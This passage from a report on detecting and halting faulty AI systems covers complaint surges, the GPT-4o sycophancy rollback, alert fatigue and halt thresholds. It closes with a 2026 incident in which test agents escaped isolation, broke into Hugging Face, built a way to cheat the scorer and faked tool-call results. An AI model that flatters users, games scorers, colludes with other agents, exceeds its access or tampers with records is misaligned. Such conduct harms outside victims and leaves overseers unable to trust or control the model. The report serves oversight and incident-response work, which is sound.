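| Calls from affected third parties | Harm outside the application | Harm that nobody can connect to the company |

Staff then have to group reports that describe the same fault, remove duplicates, judge severity and pass the serious cases to someone who can trigger a halt. Companies rarely publish how long each step takes. At Anthropic in 2025, grouping seems to have been the slow step, since staff mistook the first complaints for ordinary variation for about three weeks.

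Reports are hard to group when they lack detail. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Developers told the researchers that to fix a flaw, they need to know which model and version produced it, where the reporter was and how the reporter accessed the model. People can use Claude, for example, through a website, an API or another company's product. Most of the systems ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text field. A rating button can avoid this problem by automatically attaching the response identifier, which lets staff find the trace.

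Counting how many different people report a fault avoids two mistakes in handling duplicate reports. If staff count every message, one angry customer who writes 40 times looks like a widespread fault. If they close each new report as "already known", they can't tell that the fault is spreading.

Severity matters because a rare, serious failure never produces a surge of reports. The service described earlier deletes a customer's data ten times a day. If 30% of the victims complain immediately, the first complaint arrives after eight hours on average, whereas a judge model that reads 1% of outputs takes an average of 12.5 days to catch a deletion. But if the service also receives 50 unrelated reports an hour, that complaint arrives among about 400 others, and staff have to recognise it without waiting for a second one.

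### How long a surge takes to show

For milder faults, staff usually have to wait until the number of reports is clearly above normal. Suppose a fault affects 10,000 users an hour and 0.1% of them report it, which adds 10 reports an hour to the usual 50. If reports arrive independently, the standard deviation of the usual count over t hours is √(50t). A common rule raises an alert when the excess reaches three standard deviations, which chance alone produces in about one check in 740. The expected excess reaches that level when

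10t = 3 × √(50t), so t = 9 × 50 ÷ 10² = 4.5 hours.

By then the service has received about 270 reports instead of 225, and the fault has affected 45,000 users. The alert comes later than this about half the time, because the actual count varies around its average.

| Change to the example | Extra reports an hour | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4.5 hours |
| 0.2% of affected users report | 20 | 1.1 hours |
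| 0.05% of affected users report | 5 | 18 hours |
| The fault affects 1,000 users an hour | 1 | 19 days |
| Staff compare only reports of the same kind, normally 5 an hour | 10 | 27 minutes |
| Normal counts vary twice as widely as chance predicts | 10 | 18 hours |

The wait is inversely proportional to the square of the number of extra reports an hour. A fault that affects a tenth as many people an hour therefore takes a hundred times as long to detect and affects ten times as many people in that time (450,000 in this example). The 27-minute figure is rough because the counts are small, but it shows why grouping is worth the effort.

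These waits assume that people report a fault immediately. If they typically take a day to notice it, the alert comes a day later. They may also never report it. Attendees at NIST's workshops told Rao and colleagues that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys, or answer them only when unhappy. If that bias stays constant, a surge can still show, but the reports are a poor estimate of how common a fault is.

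### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before release | Some expert testers say the model feels slightly off; other tests look good, and OpenAI decides to launch |
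| Thursday 24 April | The rollout begins |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout finishes |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model falls short of expectations, and late that night changes its standing instructions |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI begins a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |

Detection took about three days. The change to the instructions reduced the harm within hours, but the full rollback wasn't finished until about five days after the release began. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

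Five days is short compared with the median of 15 for Anthropic's quality faults. One likely reason is that the update reached everyone, while Anthropic's routing bug at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model. The update also attracted public attention. Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, called it a big story and had already heard from several journalists who wanted to write about it. OpenAI spent the weekend monitoring usage and internal signals as well as user feedback. It thanked the people who had spoken up, but did not say in either of its posts how many complaints it received or which signal was decisive.

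In hands-on testing before the release, testers were mostly concerned about the model's tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release process included no test for it. The company had to weigh a few testers' impressions against good results elsewhere, including an A/B test, in which a small group of users tries the new version while others keep the old one. Those users seemed to like the update, so OpenAI launched it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

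### Why ratings fail when users like the fault

Suppose 1,000 people an hour rate a chatbot's answers, and 850 normally give a thumbs-up. After an update, the chatbot starts flattering everyone. Sixty people who would have given a thumbs-down now give a thumbs-up, while 20 are put off and switch the other way. Approval rises from 85% to 89%. An alert for falling approval would not fire, and collecting ten times as many ratings would only make the team more confident that the update was an improvement.

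If the 20 people who were put off also wrote complaints, the surge would be noticeable in about an hour against the usual 50 complaints an hour. Ratings can hide a fault that more users like than dislike, but satisfied users don't lower a count of complaints. An operator can also read some of the answers when approval jumps for no known reason.

People rate an answer when they receive it, but the harm from bad advice may come weeks later. OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

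OpenAI had also used ratings to train the update, adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the set of reward signals that a model learns to score well on. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test then measured ratings again, along with users' preferences between answers and their usage patterns. A model trained to earn approval will probably do well on a test of approval, so the test was not an independent check. The refund agent that IBM found had the same problem, since good reviews both encouraged the bad refunds and made the agent look successful.

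After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to rely more on hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release. It said it would announce even subtle updates, which it had not done this time. Announcements could make reports more useful, because a user who knows the model changed on Thursday can say whether the problem began then.

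### Reading the output as a user would

People can also look for faults without waiting for a complaint. Reading the output revealed about 70% of the silent failures in Wu's personal-assistant system, such as when a digest looked shallow or the previous day's analysis had not arrived. Wu now sets aside 30 minutes a week only to read the output. If a fault begins at a random time, the next weekly reading comes 3.5 days later on average and seven days later at most.

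Some failures would have been hard for another reader to catch. They included more fail-plausible output, like the digest about a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face. In one case, the system stored an automatic alert in the chat history. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the assistant told them to give a system program full access to the disk. In another, an evening digest announced a software release that had never happened. The user owned the software and knew this was false, but a customer might have believed it.

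The 70% figure may therefore not apply elsewhere, and Wu acknowledges that it may reflect an unusually attentive operator. The study does more to show that reading the output can reveal faults that thousands of tests miss than to show that ordinary users will report most faults.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes an attempt to automate this reading. Each day, a program checks the system's output against five rules based on past failures, such as an error code in text meant for the user. If the output matches a rule, a judge model reads the text and must quote the evidence for its verdict word for word. The program discards any quotation it can't find in the original.

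In tests on stored examples, the rules caught all six known failures and raised no false alarms on four good outputs. They caught none of four new kinds of false story. Four is a small sample, since a detector that catches half of new patterns would miss four in a row one time in 16. But the design makes such misses likely because the judge receives only what the rules flag, so a new kind of story may never reach it.

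Wu set the criteria for switching the program on, and the rules for analysing its results, before looking at the relevant data. The program first ran for 26 days recording its verdicts without affecting anything, then for 12 recorded days when it was able to alert someone. It flagged nothing in either period. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, can't be calculated from zero alerts, so Wu reports it as undefined. A later count found 56 more daily records without an alert.

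The output had faults that the quiet records did not show. On 18 August, the operator read a nightly summary and found two false labels about the credibility of sources, one of which the model had invented. The program's rules could not detect either label, and Wu added a sixth rule the same day. Automation was useful for rechecking known faults, but a person had to find this new one.

Of 24 past incidents that Wu labelled, 16 left no trace in the text sent to the user, so even a perfect reader of that text would have missed them. The program could have fully detected only three of the 24. It also had ten silent failures of its own during development. In one, it read only the first 2,000 characters of a complete document and reported that the document was cut off.

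### Flaw reports from outsiders

Outside researchers can report a flaw before it causes misbehaviour in real use, which gives the company time to act. Software security has long-established procedures for this. A researcher tells the vendor privately, the vendor prepares a fix, and a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can bring in other affected companies. Research that Longpre and colleagues cite found that such disclosure greatly speeds up the release of fixes.

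A 2026 survey describes flaw reporting for AI as decades behind. A 2025 paper by Longpre and others had called for improvements, but the survey found that many AI researchers still didn't know which reporting channels existed or which one applied to the flaw they had found. Developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. Some researchers post their findings on social media instead, where attackers can read them too.

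The forms also differ widely. OpenAI's security form has seven fields, while one run by MITRE, a US non-profit, has 53. Longer forms help the recipient assess a flaw but discourage people from reporting it. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. Recipients said they need to know whether a flaw is already public, because that affects its priority, but only CERT's and Google's forms include a question about this.

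Researchers may also find that the flaw they want to report is out of scope. Many companies pay for reports of security vulnerabilities but send complaints about harmful content, bias or misuse elsewhere, and some reward programmes are by invitation only. Handling the evidence can also carry legal risk. If an image model produces child sexual abuse material, keeping or submitting a copy may be a crime, and few of the reporting systems explain what to do.

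A flaw that affects several companies' models causes further delay. Some attack prompts work on many models, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. If a prompt works on five companies' models and the researcher reports it to only one, the other four may not learn of it until somebody else reports or uses it.

Longpre and colleagues built a shared form, FLARE-AI, to reduce this work. It has six required fields, asks further questions only where they apply, and can send one report to several developers, coordinators and databases. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and security researchers tried early versions on flaws they had found. Several organisations have agreed to receive its reports. The team has not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster responses. A faster form also wouldn't help if the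 report then waited in the recipient's queue.

### People who are not users

An AI system can harm people who have never used it. A hiring tool may reject a qualified applicant, or an agent may email false accusations to a stranger. These people have no rating button and often no account. They may not know that an AI system was involved or which company ran it. A rejected applicant usually can't investigate, but a company with its own security staff can, as Hugging Face did when it detected the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents.

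Some harms are invisible to each person who suffers them. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 12% of qualified applicants over 50 and 6% of younger ones. Each applicant sees only their own rejection, which could have many explanations. Rao and colleagues cite the same problem with incident reports, which may miss a harm spread across thousands of people.

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose letting anyone who interacts with a system report a suspected problem, then pooling the reports over time to look for patterns. A job applicant, for example, could report a suspicion without proof. Pooled reports could suggest that older applicants are having trouble, but they can't establish rejection rates without the total number of applicants, which the employer would have to supply. Rao and colleagues note Dai's warning that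 people won't report if it takes too much effort or if they don't know they can.

A deployer can make such reports easier by including a contact address and a run identifier in every message or decision its system sends. A stranger who receives a false accusation could then quote the identifier, and staff could find the trace without asking for an account number. Opening the channel to everyone would bring in more spam and mistaken reports. If the usual number of reports doubled, a surge of the same size would take twice as long to detect, unless staff counted reports from outsiders separately.

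## From an alert to a decision to stop

Someone has to read and assess an alert before it counts as detection, whether it comes from a monitor or from a surge of complaints. In the invented refund case, the ticket waited 20 hours before anyone read it. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) treats the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision as one sign that a team has too many. *After the Breach* (2024) attributes the 2013 data breach at Target, a US retailer, to a true alert that analysts missed.

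### Nine true alerts among a thousand

Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs a day, and one run in 100,000 is bad. A monitor catches 90% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the good ones. Each day, it flags nine of the ten bad runs and about 1,000 good ones, so only about one alert in 112 is correct.

Judging an alert by the monitor's accuracy while overlooking how rare bad runs are is an example of the base-rate fallacy, an idea from psychology that Stefan Axelsson applied to intrusion detection in 2000. Erbacher (2022) argues in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that the field still lacks a clear idea of how low a false-alarm rate has to be. For half of the alerts in this example to be true, the monitor could wrongly flag at most nine good runs in a million, about 110 times fewer than it does.

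*After the Breach* gives 15 minutes per alert as an example of an analyst's time budget. At that pace, 1,009 alerts a day take 252 hours to review, which is full-time work for about 32 people. A second monitor that rereads only the flagged runs can reduce this workload. In the table, the second monitor is assumed to keep 90% of the true alerts.

| Alerts that reach a person | True, per day | False, per day | Share that are true | Reading time per day |
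|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the first monitor flags | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 252 hours |
| After a second monitor that keeps 2% of the false alerts | 8.1 | 20 | 29% | 7 hours |
| After a second monitor that keeps 20% of them | 8.1 | 200 | 3.9% | 52 hours |

The last row may be more realistic if both monitors use similar models and so make similar mistakes.

Greater accuracy alone won't remove every needless alert. In a qualitative study with 21 security practitioners, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic found that most supposed false positives were "benign triggers", meaning true alarms with a legitimate explanation. An alert about an agent deleting 400 files would be a benign trigger if the user had asked for the deletion. A second monitor can dismiss that alert only if it can read the user's request.

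Grouping alerts by cause also saves time. If the 1,000 false alerts come from 40 causes, such as a nightly job that deletes temporary files, a reviewer can read one alert for each cause and close the rest together. Even if each of the nine true alerts must be read separately, the reviewer reads only 49 alerts, which takes about 12 hours. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that security rules cause significantly more work if they don't limit repeated alerts or don't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. A security centre that applied the paper's design principles cut its workload without losing coverage.

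A reviewer could close the alert for a bad deletion along with the routine ones. Permanent exceptions are riskier, and according to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) they accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. An exception for the clean-up job's folder could outlast the job, and an agent could then delete something important there without raising an alert.

Grouping alerts by machine or account works differently, because several weak signs in one place can add up to strong evidence. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outbound traffic on the same computer within a day. Any one of these might not deserve a review, but together they suggest malware. The researchers scored alerts by severity, number, variety, rarity and irregular timing,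 and tested the scores on eight datasets from one company network and four test environments. With all five factors, a true alert ranked above a false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% for severity alone.

Reviewers can then work down the list until their time runs out. But even at 92%, about 80 of the 1,000 false alerts would rank above a typical true one, and reading those would take 20 hours.

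### What false alarms do to reviewers

People also respond differently after many false alarms. In *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue in intensive care*, a nurse describes a patient whose blood pressure suddenly dropped while a colleague had her back turned. Somebody had silenced the alarm, so nobody noticed in time. The patient survived but recovered less well than hoped. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which 86% to 99.5% of patient monitor alarms were false.

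Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, measured how 112 primary-care clinicians responded to more than a million automatic reminders. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per patient visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share that repeated an earlier reminder for the same patient. Responses to newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, so it seems clinicians were not simply getting used to them. The study compared clinicians with one another, so other differences between them may explain part of the result. If the result carries over to AI monitoring, removing repeated alerts should help more than changing how alerts look.

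Severity levels seem to keep responses to the most urgent alarms fast even when alarms are frequent. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, recorded 396,011 alarms in two months at three Swedish hospitals. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm the most severe alarms and 132 seconds to confirm less severe ones. The response to severe alarms slowed by one second for every 128 additional alarms an hour, while the response to the others slowed by one second for about every five. Part of the gap may be because the less severe alarms stopped by themselves if the patient's readings returned to normal.

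The experimental evidence is less clear. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), 51 people recruited through a US university each judged 50 simulated login alarms. Half of the alarms were false for one group, and 86% for the other. The second group took about 40% longer, and a median of 33% of its escalations were correct, compared with 80% in the first group. Much of that difference would appear even if both groups judged each alarm equally well, because the second group saw more false alarms that it could escalate by mistake. Both groups made the right decision about three-quarters of the time and did not differ significantly in how many true alarms they caught.

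Each session lasted about an hour, which is too short to show the effect of months of false alarms. In an earlier phishing-email experiment that the paper discusses, people did miss more attacks when 99% of the messages were harmless. In the million-run service, about the same share of alerts are false before the second monitor.

Better instructions somewhat improve how people respond to alarms. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, intensive-care nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before they received a manual and 46.9% afterwards. The other responses included silencing an alarm or ignoring it.

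### How sure to be before stopping

An operator doesn't need to be sure that a system is misbehaving before halting it. Let p be the probability of misbehaviour, V the harm that a halt would still prevent and C the cost of the good work it would interrupt. A halt is worthwhile on average if p × V is greater than C, or

p > C ÷ V.

In the earlier incident with constant harm of $10,000 an hour, a halt at hour 48 still prevents $240,000. If a needless halt costs $6,000, the threshold is 6,000 ÷ 240,000, or 2.5%. (The formula assumes that a justified halt also costs $6,000. If it costs nothing, the threshold is C ÷ (C + V), or 2.4%.)

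Suppose the same sums are at stake in every flagged run. An alert from the first monitor has a 0.9% chance of being true, which justifies a closer look but not a halt. Halting after all 1,009 alerts would cost about $6.1 million a day and prevent $2.2 million of harm. If the second monitor keeps only 2% of the false alerts, the chance that an alert is true rises to 29%. Halting after each of the remaining 28 alerts, without anyone reading them first, would cost about $170,000 a day and prevent $1.9 million of harm.

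The threshold for halting rises as less harm remains to prevent. In the constant-harm incident, it is 1.25% at hour 24 and 5% at hour 60. In the last 36 minutes, a halt would do more harm than it prevented, even if the operator were certain of the misbehaviour.

In practice, V is often a guess. If it could be anything from $24,000 to $2.4 million, the threshold could be anything from 25% to 0.25%. An operator can still agree on a rough figure for each kind of alert in advance, so that the person on call doesn't have to work it out when the alert arrives. The rule also counts only average losses, so a firm that couldn't survive a loss like Knight's should halt on weaker evidence than the rule requires.

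### Smaller halts on weaker evidence

A narrower halt interrupts less good work, so it needs less evidence. The table gives invented figures for the refund agent.

| Halt | Cost if needless | Harm prevented if the alert is right | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one run | $10 | $20,000 | 0.05% |
| Remove the refund tool | $500 | $200,000 | 0.25% |
| Shut down the whole agent | $6,000 | $240,000 | 2.5% |

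A wide halt is harder to justify where a narrow one already works. An alert with a 0.9% chance of being true would justify removing the tool but not shutting down the agent. Once the tool is gone, a shutdown costs another $5,500 and prevents only another $40,000 of harm, so it is justified only if the alert has at least about a 14% chance of being true.

To use a narrow halt, someone has to know what to stop. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) notes that some intrusion detectors correctly flag an attack but list thousands of unprioritised items, so analysts have no clear way to block the attack. An alert about an agent can at least identify the run, the tool and the credentials involved. A wrong diagnosis can make a partial halt harmful, as Knight's staff found when they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working.

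A partial halt can also stop too much or too little. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (Metere, 2026) describes software that supervises agents on computing clusters. When the software killed one of 16 connected parts of a physics simulation, the whole simulation stopped because the other parts couldn't continue without it. When it killed one of 16 independent agents, the other 15 finished normally. In an early version, the signal to pause or kill reached an agent but not the simulation the agent had launched, so the software now signals every process the agent started.

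### When waiting is worthwhile

The 2.5% threshold compares halting now with never halting, but an operator can often investigate first. Suppose the probability of misbehaviour is 5%, the harm is $10,000 an hour and an hour's investigation would show whether the system is misbehaving. Waiting costs 5% of $10,000, or $500 on average. It gives a 95% chance of avoiding a needless $6,000 halt, which is worth $5,700. The operator should investigate first, even though 5% is twice the threshold.

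At a probability of 50%, waiting the same hour costs $5,000 and saves $3,000, so the operator should halt at once. The cost and the saving are equal at 37.5%, and waiting is better only below that threshold. A quicker investigation raises the threshold, to about 88% if it takes only five minutes.

Waiting is useful only if new evidence arrives in the meantime. At 5%, leaving an alert in a queue for 20 hours costs $10,000 on average and produces no new evidence. Waiting is also a poor choice when the harm would be sudden, such as the deletion of a database. Pausing that one run during the investigation costs little and protects the database.

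### Stops by rule and stops by people

A rule can act faster than a person can read an alert. In Metere's system, an agent may run only while it holds a lease, a permission that lasts ten seconds in the agent test. A group of coordinating programs renews the lease as long as the agent's machine reports no tampering. When Metere killed two of the four coordinators, all 16 agents paused within 7.9 seconds, as their leases ran out. They resumed about two seconds after the coordinators restarted. Metere works for the company that makes the system, and the test ran on a single computer.

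The rule could detect missing permission but not bad work. In one test, the agents had to measure the pressure of a simulated fluid, and only five of the 16 reported a result within 1% of the value their own logs supported. The system let the others continue because they had broken none of its rules. Someone had to recalculate the results to find the errors.

Rules also cause needless halts, which can affect every agent at once. During development, 16 agents started at the same moment, tried to use the same security device, and all halted, although the device was genuine. A coordinator crash can also pause every agent if there are only two coordinators, whereas a group of four can lose one and keep running.

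US stock exchanges adopted automatic market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, trading pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, unless the fall comes late in the day. Nobody has to establish why prices fell, and trading restarts without a separate decision. The rule paused trading four times in March 2020. The pauses are meant to give traders time to think, and nobody knows what would have happened without them, so they didn't necessarily fail on the three days when the index closed below the level that had triggered the pause.

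China fared worse with the rule it introduced in January 2016, which paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market early after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market early on two of its first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of the opening, and regulators then suspended it. One explanation is that traders rushed to sell before a halt could stop them, which economists call the magnet effect. Customers who expected a company to suspend refunds might similarly rush to claim them.

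People can weigh evidence that no rule covers, but only if they know the decision is theirs. Almost everyone Johansson and colleagues interviewed thought the whole team shared responsibility for alarms. One physician said an alarm could go unanswered when the nurse was away, because the others each assumed someone else would deal with it. A company can avoid this by naming one person per shift who may remove a tool or stop an agent without asking a manager. The hypothetical refund agent would have stopped up to 40 minutes sooner if nobody had needed the manager's approval to stop it.

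At night, the person on call has to wake up, log in and read the trace. A rule could pause the flagged run immediately and page that person, then remove the tool if nobody has cleared the alert within 30 minutes. The person on call also needs the authority to lift the halt. Otherwise a false alarm at 03:00 could keep the tool offline until the manager arrives at 09:00. Losing six hours of work would make a needless halt more harmful, so a higher probability of misbehaviour would be needed to justify halting.

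## Where the delay arose in the agent incidents of 2026

Between 27 June and 19 July 2026, OpenAI received three alerts about agents taking a cybersecurity test. After the first, on-call staff let the test continue. After the second, they repaired the damage, and testing resumed two days later. Agents then broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI began permanently stopping the tests only after the third alert, six days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off.

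The incident happened during an internal evaluation using ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the evaluation without the classifiers, standing instructions and automatic reviews that it uses for customers, so the incident doesn't show how well OpenAI monitors the products it sells. An unreleased research model drove most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents still reached real systems, running commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloading four private code repositories.

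### Signals and decisions at OpenAI

The table is based on the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August 2026. The package server is an internal service that agents fetch software from.

| Date (UTC) | Signal | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a message for other agents on the package server | None reported |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the messages, and agents reaching the internet without permission | None reported |
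| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about traffic inside the research network | Responders trace it to ExploitGym; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert follows an outage of the package server | Responders find that agents had administrator access, take the server offline and revoke credentials |
| 7 July | None reported | Cyber evaluations resume with a rebuilt server |
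| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by unidentified AI agents | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | At 12:03, an alert reports unusual use of internal accounts | At 17:37, responders begin stopping ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Hugging Face's records match OpenAI's | OpenAI links the two incidents and blocks the test entirely |
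| 29 July | OpenAI finds one more version of the research model in use | OpenAI shuts it down |

The messaging went on for 54 days before the first halt, on 5 July. Apparently nobody noticed it for the first 14 days. Another 32 days passed between when the internal team noticed it and the first alert, and OpenAI does not say whether that team told anyone. The last eight days followed a decision not to stop. Responders acted faster on the server, taking it offline the day they found the administrator access.

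Before the decision on 27 June, responders had found that agents were using the package server both as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network, so the decision was not a failure of detection in the usual sense. But an alert about hacking is easy to dismiss when the agents' task is to hack. The responders' findings also seem not to have spread widely. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the message board on 5 and 6 July.

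All three alerts came on a weekend. OpenAI does not link the timing to its decisions, but weekend staff may have had fewer people to consult.

After the restart on 7 July, detection took much longer than the response. Agents regained internet access at 00:06 on 8 July, and the next alert came eleven and a half days later. Responders then took 5 hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the runs. OpenAI doesn't say when anyone first read the alert, so the split of that time between recognition, decision and halt is unknown. The introduction to its report dates the first containment measures to 20 July, a day later than the report's table of events does.

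The halt also took days to complete. By 23 July, OpenAI had reports that everything using the research model's family had been shut down. It stopped related training on 25 July and found the last version on 29 July, ten days after the first runs stopped.

### What the agents' traces contained

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sent three researchers to OpenAI for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) analyses about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. It reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

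Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They tried to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), within four hours they had developed a universal way to cheat. They then spent days trying to get past a check on how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI had never switched that check on.

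There was plenty of evidence well before the break-in. Within a few hours of the first message on the main board, on the evening of 8 July, more than 50 agents had joined and exchanged over a thousand messages. Counting the runs that wrote to the same unexpected place could have raised an alarm about two days before the first leak from Hugging Face. The agents also stated in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and explained why they joined.

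A team short of reviewers could have started with the hardest tasks. OpenAI reports that no model had solved 198 of its 898 ExploitGym tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI calculated this afterwards, but an operator can identify in advance the tasks that every model fails.

Wijk and colleagues also found at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which agents had faked the recorded result of a tool call. All the cases they saw were small tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors read. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless those monitors use a different record from the one OpenAI gave the researchers. A monitor that sees only actions and results would be the most exposed to this tampering, since the agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning.

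OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the timeline of alerts and decisions comes from OpenAI and the advisers it hired.

### What a stop could still have prevented

Because a halt prevents only later harm, its possible value fell with each missed chance.

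| When OpenAI could have stopped the tests | Harm still to come |
|---|---|
| 27 June, after the first alert | The server outage, the break-in at Hugging Face and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems |
| 7 July, by not resuming | The break-in and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems |
| 16 July, when Hugging Face announced the attack | The compromise of further OpenAI systems on 19 July |
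| 19 July, within 2 hours 40 minutes of the alert | The reading of 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert |
| 19 July at 17:37, when responders began to stop it | Only what the agents would have done next |

The actual halt did not help Hugging Face, because the agents had already lost their access and nobody could undo the copying they had done.

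The first two rows hold only if the stop would have lasted until OpenAI fixed the cause, but the halt on 5 July ended before then. Responders closed the routes they had found, but agents reached the internet by another route within about a day of the restart. If an operator restarts a system with the cause still present, the halt prevents harm only until the restart.

Stopping in May might have prevented more than the table shows, because it could have changed what the research model learned. OpenAI trained the model during the weeks when the message board and the route to the internet were open. Some agents earned rewards for solving tasks by forbidden means, which would have reinforced the behaviour, and OpenAI's later review found that such probing became more common over one of the training runs. Detection in July came too late to affect that training and could only contain the behaviour.

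The break-in left little time to respond. The first Hugging Face credentials appeared on the message board 26 minutes after the leak. The group gained administrative access to several of the company's computing clusters less than 13 hours after running its first command on a Hugging Face server. Someone who read an alert within an hour could have prevented most of that escalation, though not the sharing of the first credentials.

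### When Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected and responded to the intrusion "earlier this week". *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction, which ends at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July. Wijk and colleagues note that Hugging Face reports cutting off access that day. If the company also detected the intrusion on Monday, it did so up to 58 hours after the first leak early on Saturday.

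Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* relays a different account, reported by the Wall Street Journal, in which Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. That would put detection on Saturday. Both accounts could be true if software flagged the intrusion at the weekend and staff acted on Monday. This is a guess, but it fits a change Hugging Face made afterwards so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

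Hugging Face's detector used a language model to sort security signals, and a combination of signals revealed the attack. The company then tried to analyse the attackers' commands with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to an open-weight model on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. A company that plans to investigate incidents with a model should test beforehand whether the model will process the evidence.

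OpenAI took nine days from the break-in at Hugging Face to recognise its part in it. The announcement on 16 July described a swarm of agents working from short-lived sandboxes, apparently with software built for security research. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders had found agents from a hacking test in control of an internal server, but nobody connected the two incidents. OpenAI did so on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and it contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack.

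### Whether OpenAI's safeguards would have worked

OpenAI claims its production guardrails would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. Its classifiers would have flagged the models' ExploitGym answers, and Auto-review, a second model that checks some of Codex's actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. The agents' tendency to attack systems outside their task also fell to less than 1% of its usual level when they ran with Codex's standing instructions and software.

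These results are weaker evidence about detection than they first appear. ExploitGym's tasks are to write exploits, so a classifier that flags the answers may be flagging the assigned work rather than the escape. Codex's instructions make misbehaviour rarer but don't help anyone detect it. The Auto-review result is the most relevant, but OpenAI calls it preliminary and does not say how many runs it tested.

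The more basic problem was coverage, because the monitor that read almost all the traffic of OpenAI's internal coding agents was not designed mainly for research workloads such as this test. OpenAI says that its current reasoning monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. By the time it made this claim, however, the company knew what to look for and had used the incident to improve its searches. A page would also have helped only if OpenAI had responded to it better than it did to the alert of 27 June, which came two weeks before the break-in and did not lead to a halt.

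OpenAI's announced changes address both problems:

- It is extending reasoning monitors to every workload in which a model has tools, including training and evaluations.
- It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment.
- If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.
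- It is building software that can stop all runs of a given test, agent or workload, and stop evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page.
- It is defining who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart.

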